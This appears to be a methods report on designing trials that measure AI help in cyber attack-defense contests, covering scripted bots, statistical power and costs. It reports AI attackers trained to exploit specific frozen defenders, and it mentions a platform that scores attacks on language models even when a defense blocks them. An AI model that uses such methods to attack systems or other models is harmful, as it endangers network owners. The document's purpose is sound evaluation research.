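In an audit of CAGE 4 published in November 2026, Rice and colleagues tested the standard scripted attacker and another they wrote by hand, which they call Wrecker. Wrecker can take the same actions as the standard attacker but chooses them with different probabilities. For example, when it has a foothold on a computer but hasn't yet explored the surrounding network, it tries to take full control 90 percent of the time instead of 50. It also returns more often to computers it already controls, where it can do damage.

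| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |
| H-MARL's advantage | 51 | 273 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points to Wrecker as to the other attacker. In a trial where the treatment was switching from KEEP to H-MARL, the measured effect would be 273 points against Wrecker and 51 against the other attacker. The effects are much closer as percentages, with H-MARL losing 24 percent fewer points than KEEP against Wrecker and 27 percent fewer against the other attacker. With only two defenders and two attackers, that similarity may be a coincidence.

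The 273 is also somewhat uncertain. H-MARL's −843 was its best result in six runs, and averaging the repeated runs of both defenders gives an advantage of about 260. The smaller figure of 51 is weak evidence of skill at stopping attacks, because about 40 of those points come from the penalty for restoring computers, which KEEP does about twice as often as H-MARL. That penalty was a much smaller share of the points lost to Wrecker, so the defenders' skill at limiting damage mattered more there.

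*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, September 2026) compared attackers trained by reinforcement learning with language models that had no special training for the task. Both types played against frozen defenders. There were three versions of each type, and each version played 200 games in each of three settings. An attack succeeded if it disrupted at least one computer. The table shows the best version of each type.

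| Setting | Trained attacker | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 computers | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 computers | 0.0% | 55.0% |

In Cyberwheel, another network simulator, the reversal in the larger network is far too big to be luck. But the defender may not have caused it, because the network and the length of the game changed along with the defender. The 30-point lead in the smaller network depends on comparing only the best attacker of each type. The weakest of the three trained attackers succeeded in 51 percent of games there, almost the same as the best language model.

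A trial of AI assistance could go wrong in the same way. If it compared two tools against one opponent on one network, the tool that did better might do worse against another opponent or on another network.

### Habits, ceilings and adaptation

Teams may learn a bot's habits instead of becoming better at attack or defense in general. Masukawa and colleagues tested how far an attacker can exploit a frozen defender. In their system, one language model plans an attack from a summary of earlier games, and another turns the plan into a program. They trained the planning model separately against each of four CAGE 4 defenders, rewarding plans that worked. The trained attackers increased the defenders' losses by an average of 628 percent compared with the standard script. The score of one defender, a retrained copy of KEEP, fell from −202 to −2,084.

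The same planning model without this training increased losses by 183 percent. Much of the damage therefore came from training against the particular defender, though some of the improvement may be general skill at the simulator. In Cyberwheel, where the defender sets up decoy computers, the trained system wrote a program that abandoned a target after repeated failures.

Human teams can't play thousands of practice games, but an AI agent could if it had a copy of the bot. Assisted teams might then discover the bot's patterns sooner than unassisted ones, and the measured effect of AI would include knowledge that is useless against other opponents. Letting each team play the bot only once reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a team can also spot a pattern during a long game.

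A bot can also be too weak or too strong to show what AI adds. If a team already beats a weak bot in 95 percent of matches, AI adds only about 3 percentage points to its win rate, as in the Bradley–Terry example. Against a strong bot that the team beats only 5 percent of the time, the same tool would raise its win rate to 11 percent. A small trial would probably miss either change.

Shaikh and colleagues ran into both limits. Six of their 18 combinations of attacker and setting had a success rate of zero, while all 18 broke into at least one computer in every game. The differences lay in the steps between breaking in and succeeding. In CAGE 4, one language-model attacker gained full control of a computer in 100 percent of games and another in 20 percent, but they caused disruption in only 2 and 0 percent, respectively. Recording only disruption would have shown almost no difference between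 them, so a trial should also record intermediate steps. A pilot can show whether unassisted teams find the bot too easy or too hard.

The most serious objection is that a fixed opponent doesn't adapt to AI-aided play as people would. If an AI tool writes quick patches that block a script's exact exploit but leave the underlying flaw open, the assisted team would stop every scripted attack, while a human attacker would look for a way around the patches. The script would then make AI look more useful than it is. It could also make AI look less useful if the tool's main strength is responding quickly when an opponent changes tactics.

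This objection applies less to a language-model agent because it can change its approach during a match. But it can't spend the week before the next match preparing for AI-aided opponents, as a human team might.

### Varied, hidden and replacement opponents

Researchers can use a panel of different opponents and treat it as a sample of those that teams might meet. If the effect of AI varies between opponents with a standard deviation of s, using K randomly chosen opponents contributes s/√K to the standard error. Recruiting more teams doesn't reduce this contribution. With only one opponent, researchers can't estimate s.

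In the CAGE 4 audit, Rice and colleagues tested KEEP with and without its waiting rule against ten scripted attackers. The rule's benefit ranged from 82 to 155 points, with a mean of 98.5 and a standard deviation of 20.9. The standard error is therefore 20.9/√10 = 6.6, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 113. Against the standard attacker alone, the benefit was 99.6 points, so one opponent would have been enough in this case. One opponent wasn't enough for comparing H-MARL with KEEP, and researchers can't tell in advance whether it will be.

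That confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the ten attackers aren't a random sample. Eight of them come from Masukawa and colleagues' project, and several are variants of one another. One attacker, Wrecker, also lowered KEEP's mean score from −136 against the other nine to −234 against all ten. Researchers should therefore report the result for each opponent as well as the average, and choose opponents that differ substantially. Public contests between automated systems, such as the one Singer, Adiga and colleagues propose in *The Cyber Autonomy Arena*, could supply some of these opponents.

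The surroundings may need to vary as well. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) recorded the same simulated ransomware attack in three log formats. A simple automated defender detected all five stages of the attack in every format, but in one format it correctly identified the program or computer responsible for only three of them. Another defender, which linked related log entries, did so for all five. If an AI tool had the first defender's weakness, a trial that used only one log format might miss it.

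Keeping opponents hidden until the match prevents teams from practicing against them. Researchers have to hold back whole opponents, not just change a bot's random seed. When Masukawa and colleagues trained their attackers on one set of recorded games and tested them on games with other seeds, the attacks still worked because the defender's policy was the same. Researchers should also run the matches at the same time, or the first teams to play can describe the bot to the rest.

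Replacing a bot from time to time limits what teams can learn about it, but the new one may be easier or harder to beat. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its published training program. The new copies scored −317, −219 and −190, compared with −191 for the released version. Before switching, researchers should have some assisted and some unassisted teams play both the old bot and its replacement, to see whether the score and the effect of AI change. Both groups should also switch at the same time, or the difference between the bots will look like an effect of AI.

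### Replaying attacks on an untouched copy

As an alternative to scripted opponents, researchers can let human teams play one another and then run the recorded attacks against an unpatched copy of the services. Suppose team Ash writes ten exploits, of which four succeed against team Birch and nine succeed against the unpatched copy. Ash therefore had nine working attacks, and Birch's patches stopped five of them. Counting only captures would give Ash the same result as a team with four working attacks whose opponent had patched nothing.

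Shen and colleagues use the same idea for attacks on language models. When a defense blocks an attack, their platform still sends the attack to the target model and scores the response without delivering it. This also shows when a defense deserves no credit. In one test, a deliberately minimal defense blocked nothing but had a perfect record over 30 rounds because the target model refused every attack by itself. In a hacking trial, if an attack also fails on the untouched copy, its failure in the match is not evidence of a good patch.

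Replaying recorded network traffic is difficult because the data in it expires. Kosovo Team 4 (2026), a team in the European university contest run by CyberChallenge.IT, describes a game in which flags were valid for only ten minutes. Attack programs could look up identifiers for each team's current flags, but a recording would contain old identifiers and could fail even if the flaw was still open. Collecting the attack programs and running them with new identifiers is easier, though some attacks designed to get around an opponent's patch may still fail on the original service.

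A replay doesn't remove all interference, because the teams wrote their attacks while playing each other. If Birch's AI kept three of Ash's players busy defending, Ash had fewer people writing exploits, and the replay would still show fewer working attacks. Ash may also have copied some of its exploits from Birch.

To compare defenses, researchers can save every team's patched machine at the end of the game and run the same set of attacks against each one. The set should include some attacks that no team faced during the game, because each team will have patched mainly against what its own opponents used.

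## How many teams and matches does each design need, and what does it cost?

Twelve teams are enough to detect a moderate effect of AI if every team plays both with and without it. If half the teams have AI throughout, only a very large effect can be detected reliably, because teams differ a lot in skill. A single model of a match shows how much these differences matter in each design.

### The model and its standard errors

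Suppose a team's result in a match, such as the flags it captures, follows this rule:

outcome = own attack skill − opponent's defense skill + τ × (own treatment) − δ × (opponent's treatment) + match noise

Match noise is everything that would change if the same teams replayed the match. Attack skill, defense skill and match noise are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, so one unit is one standard deviation of skill. An effect of 1 unit would lift an average attacking team above 84 percent of unassisted teams. If one unit equals 2 flags, the flag example has a τ of 1.5 units (3 flags) and a δ of 1 unit (2 flags), so τ − δ is half a unit.

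The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. Researchers calculate it by adding up the variances that don't cancel and taking the square root. All the calculations below start with 12 teams.

Suppose each team plays one match against the same fixed opponent, and six teams have AI. The opponent's skill is the same for everyone, so it cancels. Each result has a variance of 1 for attack skill plus 1 for noise, and the estimate is a difference between two averages of six:

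2/6 + 2/6 = 0.67, so the standard error of τ is √0.67 = 0.82

Now suppose the teams play six mixed matches instead. Subtracting the unassisted team's result from the assisted team's leaves the attack and defense skills of both teams, plus two noise terms. That makes a variance of 6 per match:

6/6 = 1, so the standard error of τ + δ is 1.0

In a full round robin where six teams always have AI, each team plays 11 matches. Researchers compare the two groups' attack ratings, which already allow for the opponents' defense. With n teams, half of them assisted, and m matches per team, the variance is very nearly:

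(4/n) × (1 + 1/m) = (4/12) × (1 + 1/11) = 0.364, so the standard error of τ is 0.60

In a crossover against fixed opponents, each team plays five matches with AI and five without. Subtracting one average from the other removes the team's skill altogether and leaves 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 from noise:

0.4/12 = 0.033, so the standard error of τ is 0.18

That figure requires that nothing carries over between matches and that AI helps every team equally.

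A round robin can also assign AI at random before each match, so that each team has it in about half of its matches. The 66 matches produce 132 results, about 66 of them with AI, and noise alone gives a standard error of 0.17. Estimating the teams' ratings from the same data raises the standard error to about 0.18. This schedule estimates δ with the same precision, but the crossover against fixed opponents can't estimate it.

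### From standard errors to detectable effects

*Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) explains how to turn a standard error into the smallest effect that a study would probably find. With the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all estimates would fall short. For 80 percent of them to pass, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total. The 5 and 80 percent are conventions, and J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials on poverty, lists both as typical.

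The multiplier of 2.8 is too low for small trials, because researchers also have to estimate random variation from only a few teams. Using the t distribution instead of the normal raises the multiplier to about 3.1 for two groups of six teams and 3.5 for six matches.

| Design | What it estimates | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect (× 2.8) | With small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
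| 12 teams, one match each against a fixed opponent | τ | 0.82 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 12 teams, six mixed matches | τ + δ | 1.00 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 12 teams, round robin, constant treatment | τ | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| The same, played twice | τ | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 24 teams, round robin, constant treatment | τ | 0.42 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 teams, crossover against fixed opponents | τ | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 teams, round robin, AI switched by match | τ and δ, each | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

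An effect of 1.9 would lift an average team above 97 percent of unassisted teams, so the 12-team round robin with constant treatment can reliably detect only very large effects. If τ is 1.5, as in the flag example, this design has about a 60 percent chance of producing a significant result.

A round robin with constant treatment is much worse at estimating the effect of giving everyone AI. This estimate compares matches where both teams have AI with matches where neither does, so it includes the average attack and defense skills of both groups. Its variance is 4/6 + 2/30 = 0.73, and its standard error is 0.86. If τ − δ is 0.5, the chance of detecting it is below 10 percent, and the design would need about 250 teams to raise that chance to 80 percent. The design estimates the interaction more precisely, with a standard error of 0.35, because the teams' skills cancel.

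Bloom recommends one-sided tests for studies that inform a decision about a program, and using them lowers the multiplier to 2.49. They are a poor fit for attack-defense trials because giving every team AI could raise or lower the number of flags captured, and researchers would want to detect either change.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends p-values below 0.005 for novel claims about AI's impact, on the grounds that false positives in a new field set bad precedents. This stricter threshold would raise the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.65 and the number of teams needed by about 70 percent. In the 12-team round robin, it would also increase the small-sample correction, and the minimum detectable effect would rise from 1.9 to 2.7.

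MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. In the 12-team round robin, any estimate above about 1.34 would be significant at the 5 percent level. But if the true effect were 0.5, an estimate would have to be at least 2.7 times the true effect to be significant. Significant results from small trials therefore tend to overstate the effect, and researchers should publish the confidence interval along with the estimate.

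### Why more matches can't replace more teams

In the formula (4/n) × (1 + 1/m), extra matches shrink only the 1/m term. The 1 reflects the chance difference in attack skill between the two groups, which more matches don't remove. Even with infinitely many matches, the standard error would fall only from 0.60 to 0.58.

| Teams | Matches per team | Total matches | Person-hours | Standard error of τ |
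|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 36 | 288 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 11 | 66 | 528 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 22 | 132 | 1,056 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 6 | 72 | 576 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 23 | 276 | 2,208 | 0.42 |

The person-hours assume four-person teams and one-hour matches. In the rows with six matches per team, each team plays three assisted and three unassisted opponents. With 12 teams, this shorter schedule takes a little over half as many person-hours as the full round robin and is almost as precise. Using the saved hours to add 12 teams reduces the standard error by more than a quarter.

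In the crossover, each team plays in both conditions, so differences in skill between teams cancel. Only noise remains, and playing more matches reduces it. Doubling the matches per condition from five to ten would lower the standard error from 0.18 to 0.13, as would doubling the number of teams.

The next table shows how many teams each design needs for a minimum detectable effect of 1 or 0.5, including the small-sample correction.

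| Design | Teams for an effect of 1 | Teams for an effect of 0.5 | Person-hours for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One match each against a fixed opponent | 66 | 254 | 1,016 |
| One mixed match each (τ + δ) | 100 | 382 | 1,528 |
| Six matches each, constant treatment | 40 | 150 | 3,600 |
| Crossover, five matches per condition | 6 | 15 | 600 |

Organizers of a large open contest might be able to recruit the larger numbers of teams. With 140 teams, as at FAUST CTF in 2025, and half of them assisted by AI, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be 0.17 if a team's luck is independent for each opponent, or 0.24 if the same luck affects its whole game. That is close to the precision of the crossover design, but the calculation doesn't account for copied exploits or secret use of AI.

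Most AI trials have been small by this measure. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers about 16 studies of how AI affects human performance. Only three of the studies had more than 1,000 participants, and the median had 110, enough for 27 teams of four.

Measuring teams' skill beforehand is a cheaper way to get a more precise estimate from the same teams. Bloom's formula multiplies the variance by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variance that earlier measurements predict. If a test taken without AI predicted half of the variation in attack skill, the standard error in the 12-team round robin would fall from 0.60 to 0.44, about the same as with 24 teams. GrammaTech's *Cyber Security Study Stage 3 Released* describes a 20-minute skills test for people who want to join the security research firm's hacking study. Giving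 such a test to 48 players would take 16 person-hours. A 20-minute individual test probably wouldn't predict half of the variation between teams, but predicting even a quarter would lower the standard error to 0.53.

The AI and non-AI groups don't have to be the same size. Bloom calculates that, compared with an equal split, a 60/40 split raises the minimum detectable effect by only 2 percent and a 70/30 split raises it by 9 percent. If only four of 12 teams agree to play without AI, it rises by about 6 percent.

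Recording only wins and losses makes an effect far harder to detect. Suppose each of the 12 teams plays once against a bot that unassisted teams beat half the time. By Bloom's formula for yes-or-no outcomes, the minimum detectable effect is 81 percentage points, but the win rate can rise by only 50. Even if all six assisted teams won and only three of the six unassisted teams did, the difference wouldn't be significant. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent would take about 196 teams.

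### When the assumptions change

No one knows how large match noise is for human teams in these contests. If its standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the result of a single match depends mostly on luck.

| Design | Noise of 1 | Noise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One match each against a fixed opponent | 0.82 | 1.83 |
| Six mixed matches | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| 12-team round robin, constant treatment | 0.60 | 0.78 |
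| The same, played twice | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 24-team round robin, constant treatment | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Crossover, 12 teams | 0.18 | 0.55 |

Repeating the round robin now helps noticeably, though less than adding teams. The crossover loses most of its advantage because only noise limits it. Researchers should estimate the noise in a pilot by having a few pairs of teams play each other more than once on different services.

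Draws also increase the number of matches needed in trials that count wins. Suppose the assisted team wins 70 percent of the mixed matches that have a winner. Without draws, researchers would need 49 matches between 98 different teams to detect this. If a share q of matches are drawn, they need 1/(1 − q) times as many. In the Cyber Mayhem experiment, 12 of 23 matches were draws, and at that rate researchers would need about 102 matches. CyberArena's top two agents drew 3 of their 8 matches, which would mean about 78. Flag counts or times to first capture usually show a difference between two teams that a win-loss record treats as equal.

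The crossover's standard error of 0.18 also assumes that AI helps every team by the same amount. If the effect varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.5, each team's measured difference has a variance of 0.25 + 0.4, and the standard error rises to √(0.65/12) = 0.23. If the standard deviation is 1, the standard error is 0.34, and extra matches with the same teams can't bring it below 0.29. Researchers need these larger standard errors only if they want to draw conclusions about teams other than the 12 they tested.

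The opponents are also a sample, so differences between them add to the uncertainty. If the effect of AI varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 0.5, using a single bot in every match adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance of the estimate and raises the standard error to 0.53. With five different bots, each of which every team meets once with AI and once without, the added variance is 0.25/5 = 0.05 and the standard error is 0.29. Allowing for variation between teams as well gives 0.32, which is a more realistic figure for the crossover than 0.18. The minimum detectable effect is then about 0.9 before any small-sample correction, which may be large because there are only five bots.

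Attack and defense skill are probably correlated. Among CyberArena's agents, the correlation was 0.85. If human teams are similar, the standard error for the six mixed matches rises from 1.0 to 1.25, because a team that is good at attack is usually good at defense too, and both widen the gap between teams. For τ − δ in the 12-team round robin, the standard error falls from 0.86 to 0.41, because a group that captures more through its attack skill also concedes less, so matches within the group come out about the same as matches between weaker teams.

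The guidelines on AI trials also recommend calculating power for interactions in advance. In a 12-team round robin, whether or not teams switch, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.35, so the interaction would have to be nearly 1 unit in size for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. In the flag example where effects multiply, the interaction was −1.5 flags, or −0.75 units, which the trial would detect only slightly more than half the time.

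### Paying for players, services and models

The round robin has 66 matches and takes 66 × 8 = 528 person-hours, or 11 hours per player. The crossover has 120 matches, but only one side in each is human, so it takes 120 × 4 = 480 person-hours, or 10 hours per player.

Published pay for hacking studies varies widely. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment page on a Stanford website for a study of expert hackers, offers a flat $2,000 for about 10 hours. At $200 an hour, players would cost $105,600 for the round robin and $96,000 for the crossover. GrammaTech pays between $5 and $75 for each completed objective, which it expects to take 30 to 60 minutes, and adds $150 for a set of psychological tests. At $75 an hour, the two designs would cost $39,600 and $36,000. If a trial pays by results, assisted teams will expect to earn more and may try harder, a problem that a flat fee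 avoids.

The cost of experts can lead researchers to recruit cheaper participants. Paskov and colleagues describe a researcher who studied AI in legal work and recruited law students because practicing lawyers were too expensive. Recruiting student hackers would also save money, but a tool that helps students may do little for professionals.

Every round needs a service that no team has seen, and there seems to be no standard price for one. According to 机器之心, AI agents built and checked the services for CyberArena. Each flaw had a vulnerable and a repaired version, and the agents had to show that both passed the health checks but the attack worked only on the vulnerable one. Three agents reviewed the rules, the scope for cheating and whether the flaw was exploitable, another acted as judge, and people checked the final result. This probably costs much less than writing services by hand,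 but human review still takes time.

The estimates below use Trinity's rate for players and the highest model cost in CyberArena, $30.60 per agent for a one-hour match. The other prices are assumptions: $200 to recruit and screen each player, $4,000 per service (40 hours at $100), and $20,000 to develop the bots. All matches in a round use the same service. The bots are language-model agents, so they have running costs too.

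| Design | Players' pay | Recruitment | Services | Bots and model use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 teams, one match against a fixed opponent | $9,600 | $9,600 | $4,000 | $20,600 | $43,800 |
| 12 teams, six mixed matches | $9,600 | $9,600 | $4,000 | $200 | $23,400 |
| 12 teams, round robin | $105,600 | $9,600 | $44,000 | $2,000 | $161,200 |
| 12 teams, round robin played twice | $211,200 | $9,600 | $88,000 | $4,000 | $312,800 |
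| 24 teams, six matches each | $115,200 | $19,200 | $24,000 | $2,200 | $160,600 |
| 12 teams, crossover against fixed opponents | $96,000 | $9,600 | $40,000 | $25,500 | $171,100 |

The table leaves out hosting because it is a small part of the total cost. At an assumed $1 per machine-hour and three machines per match, the round robin would cost about $200 to host and the crossover $360. Model use is also cheap, although it would cost about four times as much if each player ran a separate agent.

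For the same money, 24 teams playing six matches each give a standard error of 0.44, while 12 teams in a full round robin give 0.60. Randomly switching teams' AI access between matches in that round robin lowers the standard error to about 0.18 at no extra cost. This design gives the most precision for the money unless carryover is a serious problem.

### The scale of a large trial

These totals exclude the researchers' salaries, which can easily exceed all the other costs combined. For a sense of scale, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience carry out the steps of making a virus. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus, and on average attended 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions offered over eight weeks.

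The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization whose researcher helped to run it. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $84 per participant-hour over roughly 22,600 hours. METR reports that most of the trial's costs were fixed, so this hourly rate would understate the cost of a smaller trial. It would put the 528-hour round robin at $44,000, but employing four people for a year at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $600,000, more than any design in the table. With fixed costs that high, doubling the number of teams would increase the budget only modestly.

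METR argues that skilled staff, especially for operations, are harder to find than money, and notes that adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place. In the hacking crossover, a second AI tool would add five matches per team, or 240 person-hours, but require no new recruitment. To test next year's model, researchers would have to bring the teams back or find new ones. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running, but a hacking trial with 10 or 11 hours of play could fit into two weekends. The shorter schedule would also reduce the risk that the provider changes the model partway through. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had seen a model begin to refuse more requests after an update, with no way to return to the earlier version.

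The biology trial also shows how a wrong assumption about completion rates can leave a trial with too little power. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group to have 90 percent power, assuming that 18.8 percent would complete the main sequence of tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Only 5 of 76 people completed it without AI, and 4 of 77 with it. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pilot and expert advice had suggested that the tasks would be easier.

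Aguirre and colleagues had the same trouble with the harder attack chains in RAND's trial. Designers of an attack-defense trial should therefore pilot every service with unassisted teams and drop those that nobody can break into or that everybody breaks into within minutes. Recording intermediate steps helped in the biology trial. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step, which the main outcome did not show.

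### The designs side by side

The shared competition in this table lasts eight hours and uses six services. The two-stage design is the earlier example, with eight such competitions and 96 teams in total. Its standard error for τ − δ, estimated from the competition averages, would still be 0.59. Costs use the same prices as before and exclude research staff.

| Design | Estimand | Main threat | Unit of replication | Person-hours and cost |
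|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared competition, 12 teams | τ + δ/11 | Teams copy exploits and choose their targets | Team | 384; $112,000 |
| Two-stage design, 96 teams | τ, δ and τ − δ | Exploits leak between competitions | Team for τ, competition for δ and τ − δ | 3,072; $727,000 |
| Six mixed matches, 12 teams | τ + δ | Readers mistake the gap for τ | Match | 48; $23,000 |
| Round robin, constant treatment, 12 teams | τ, δ and their interaction | One group is stronger by luck | Team | 528; $161,000 |
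| Round robin, AI switched by match, 12 teams | τ, δ and their interaction | Carryover | Match for noise, team if effects vary | 528; $161,000 |
| One match against a fixed opponent, 12 teams | τ against that opponent | One group is stronger by luck, and the opponent may be unusual | Team | 48; $44,000 |
| Crossover against fixed opponents, 12 teams | τ against those opponents | Carryover and unrepresentative opponents | Team, and opponent if effects vary | 480; $171,000 |
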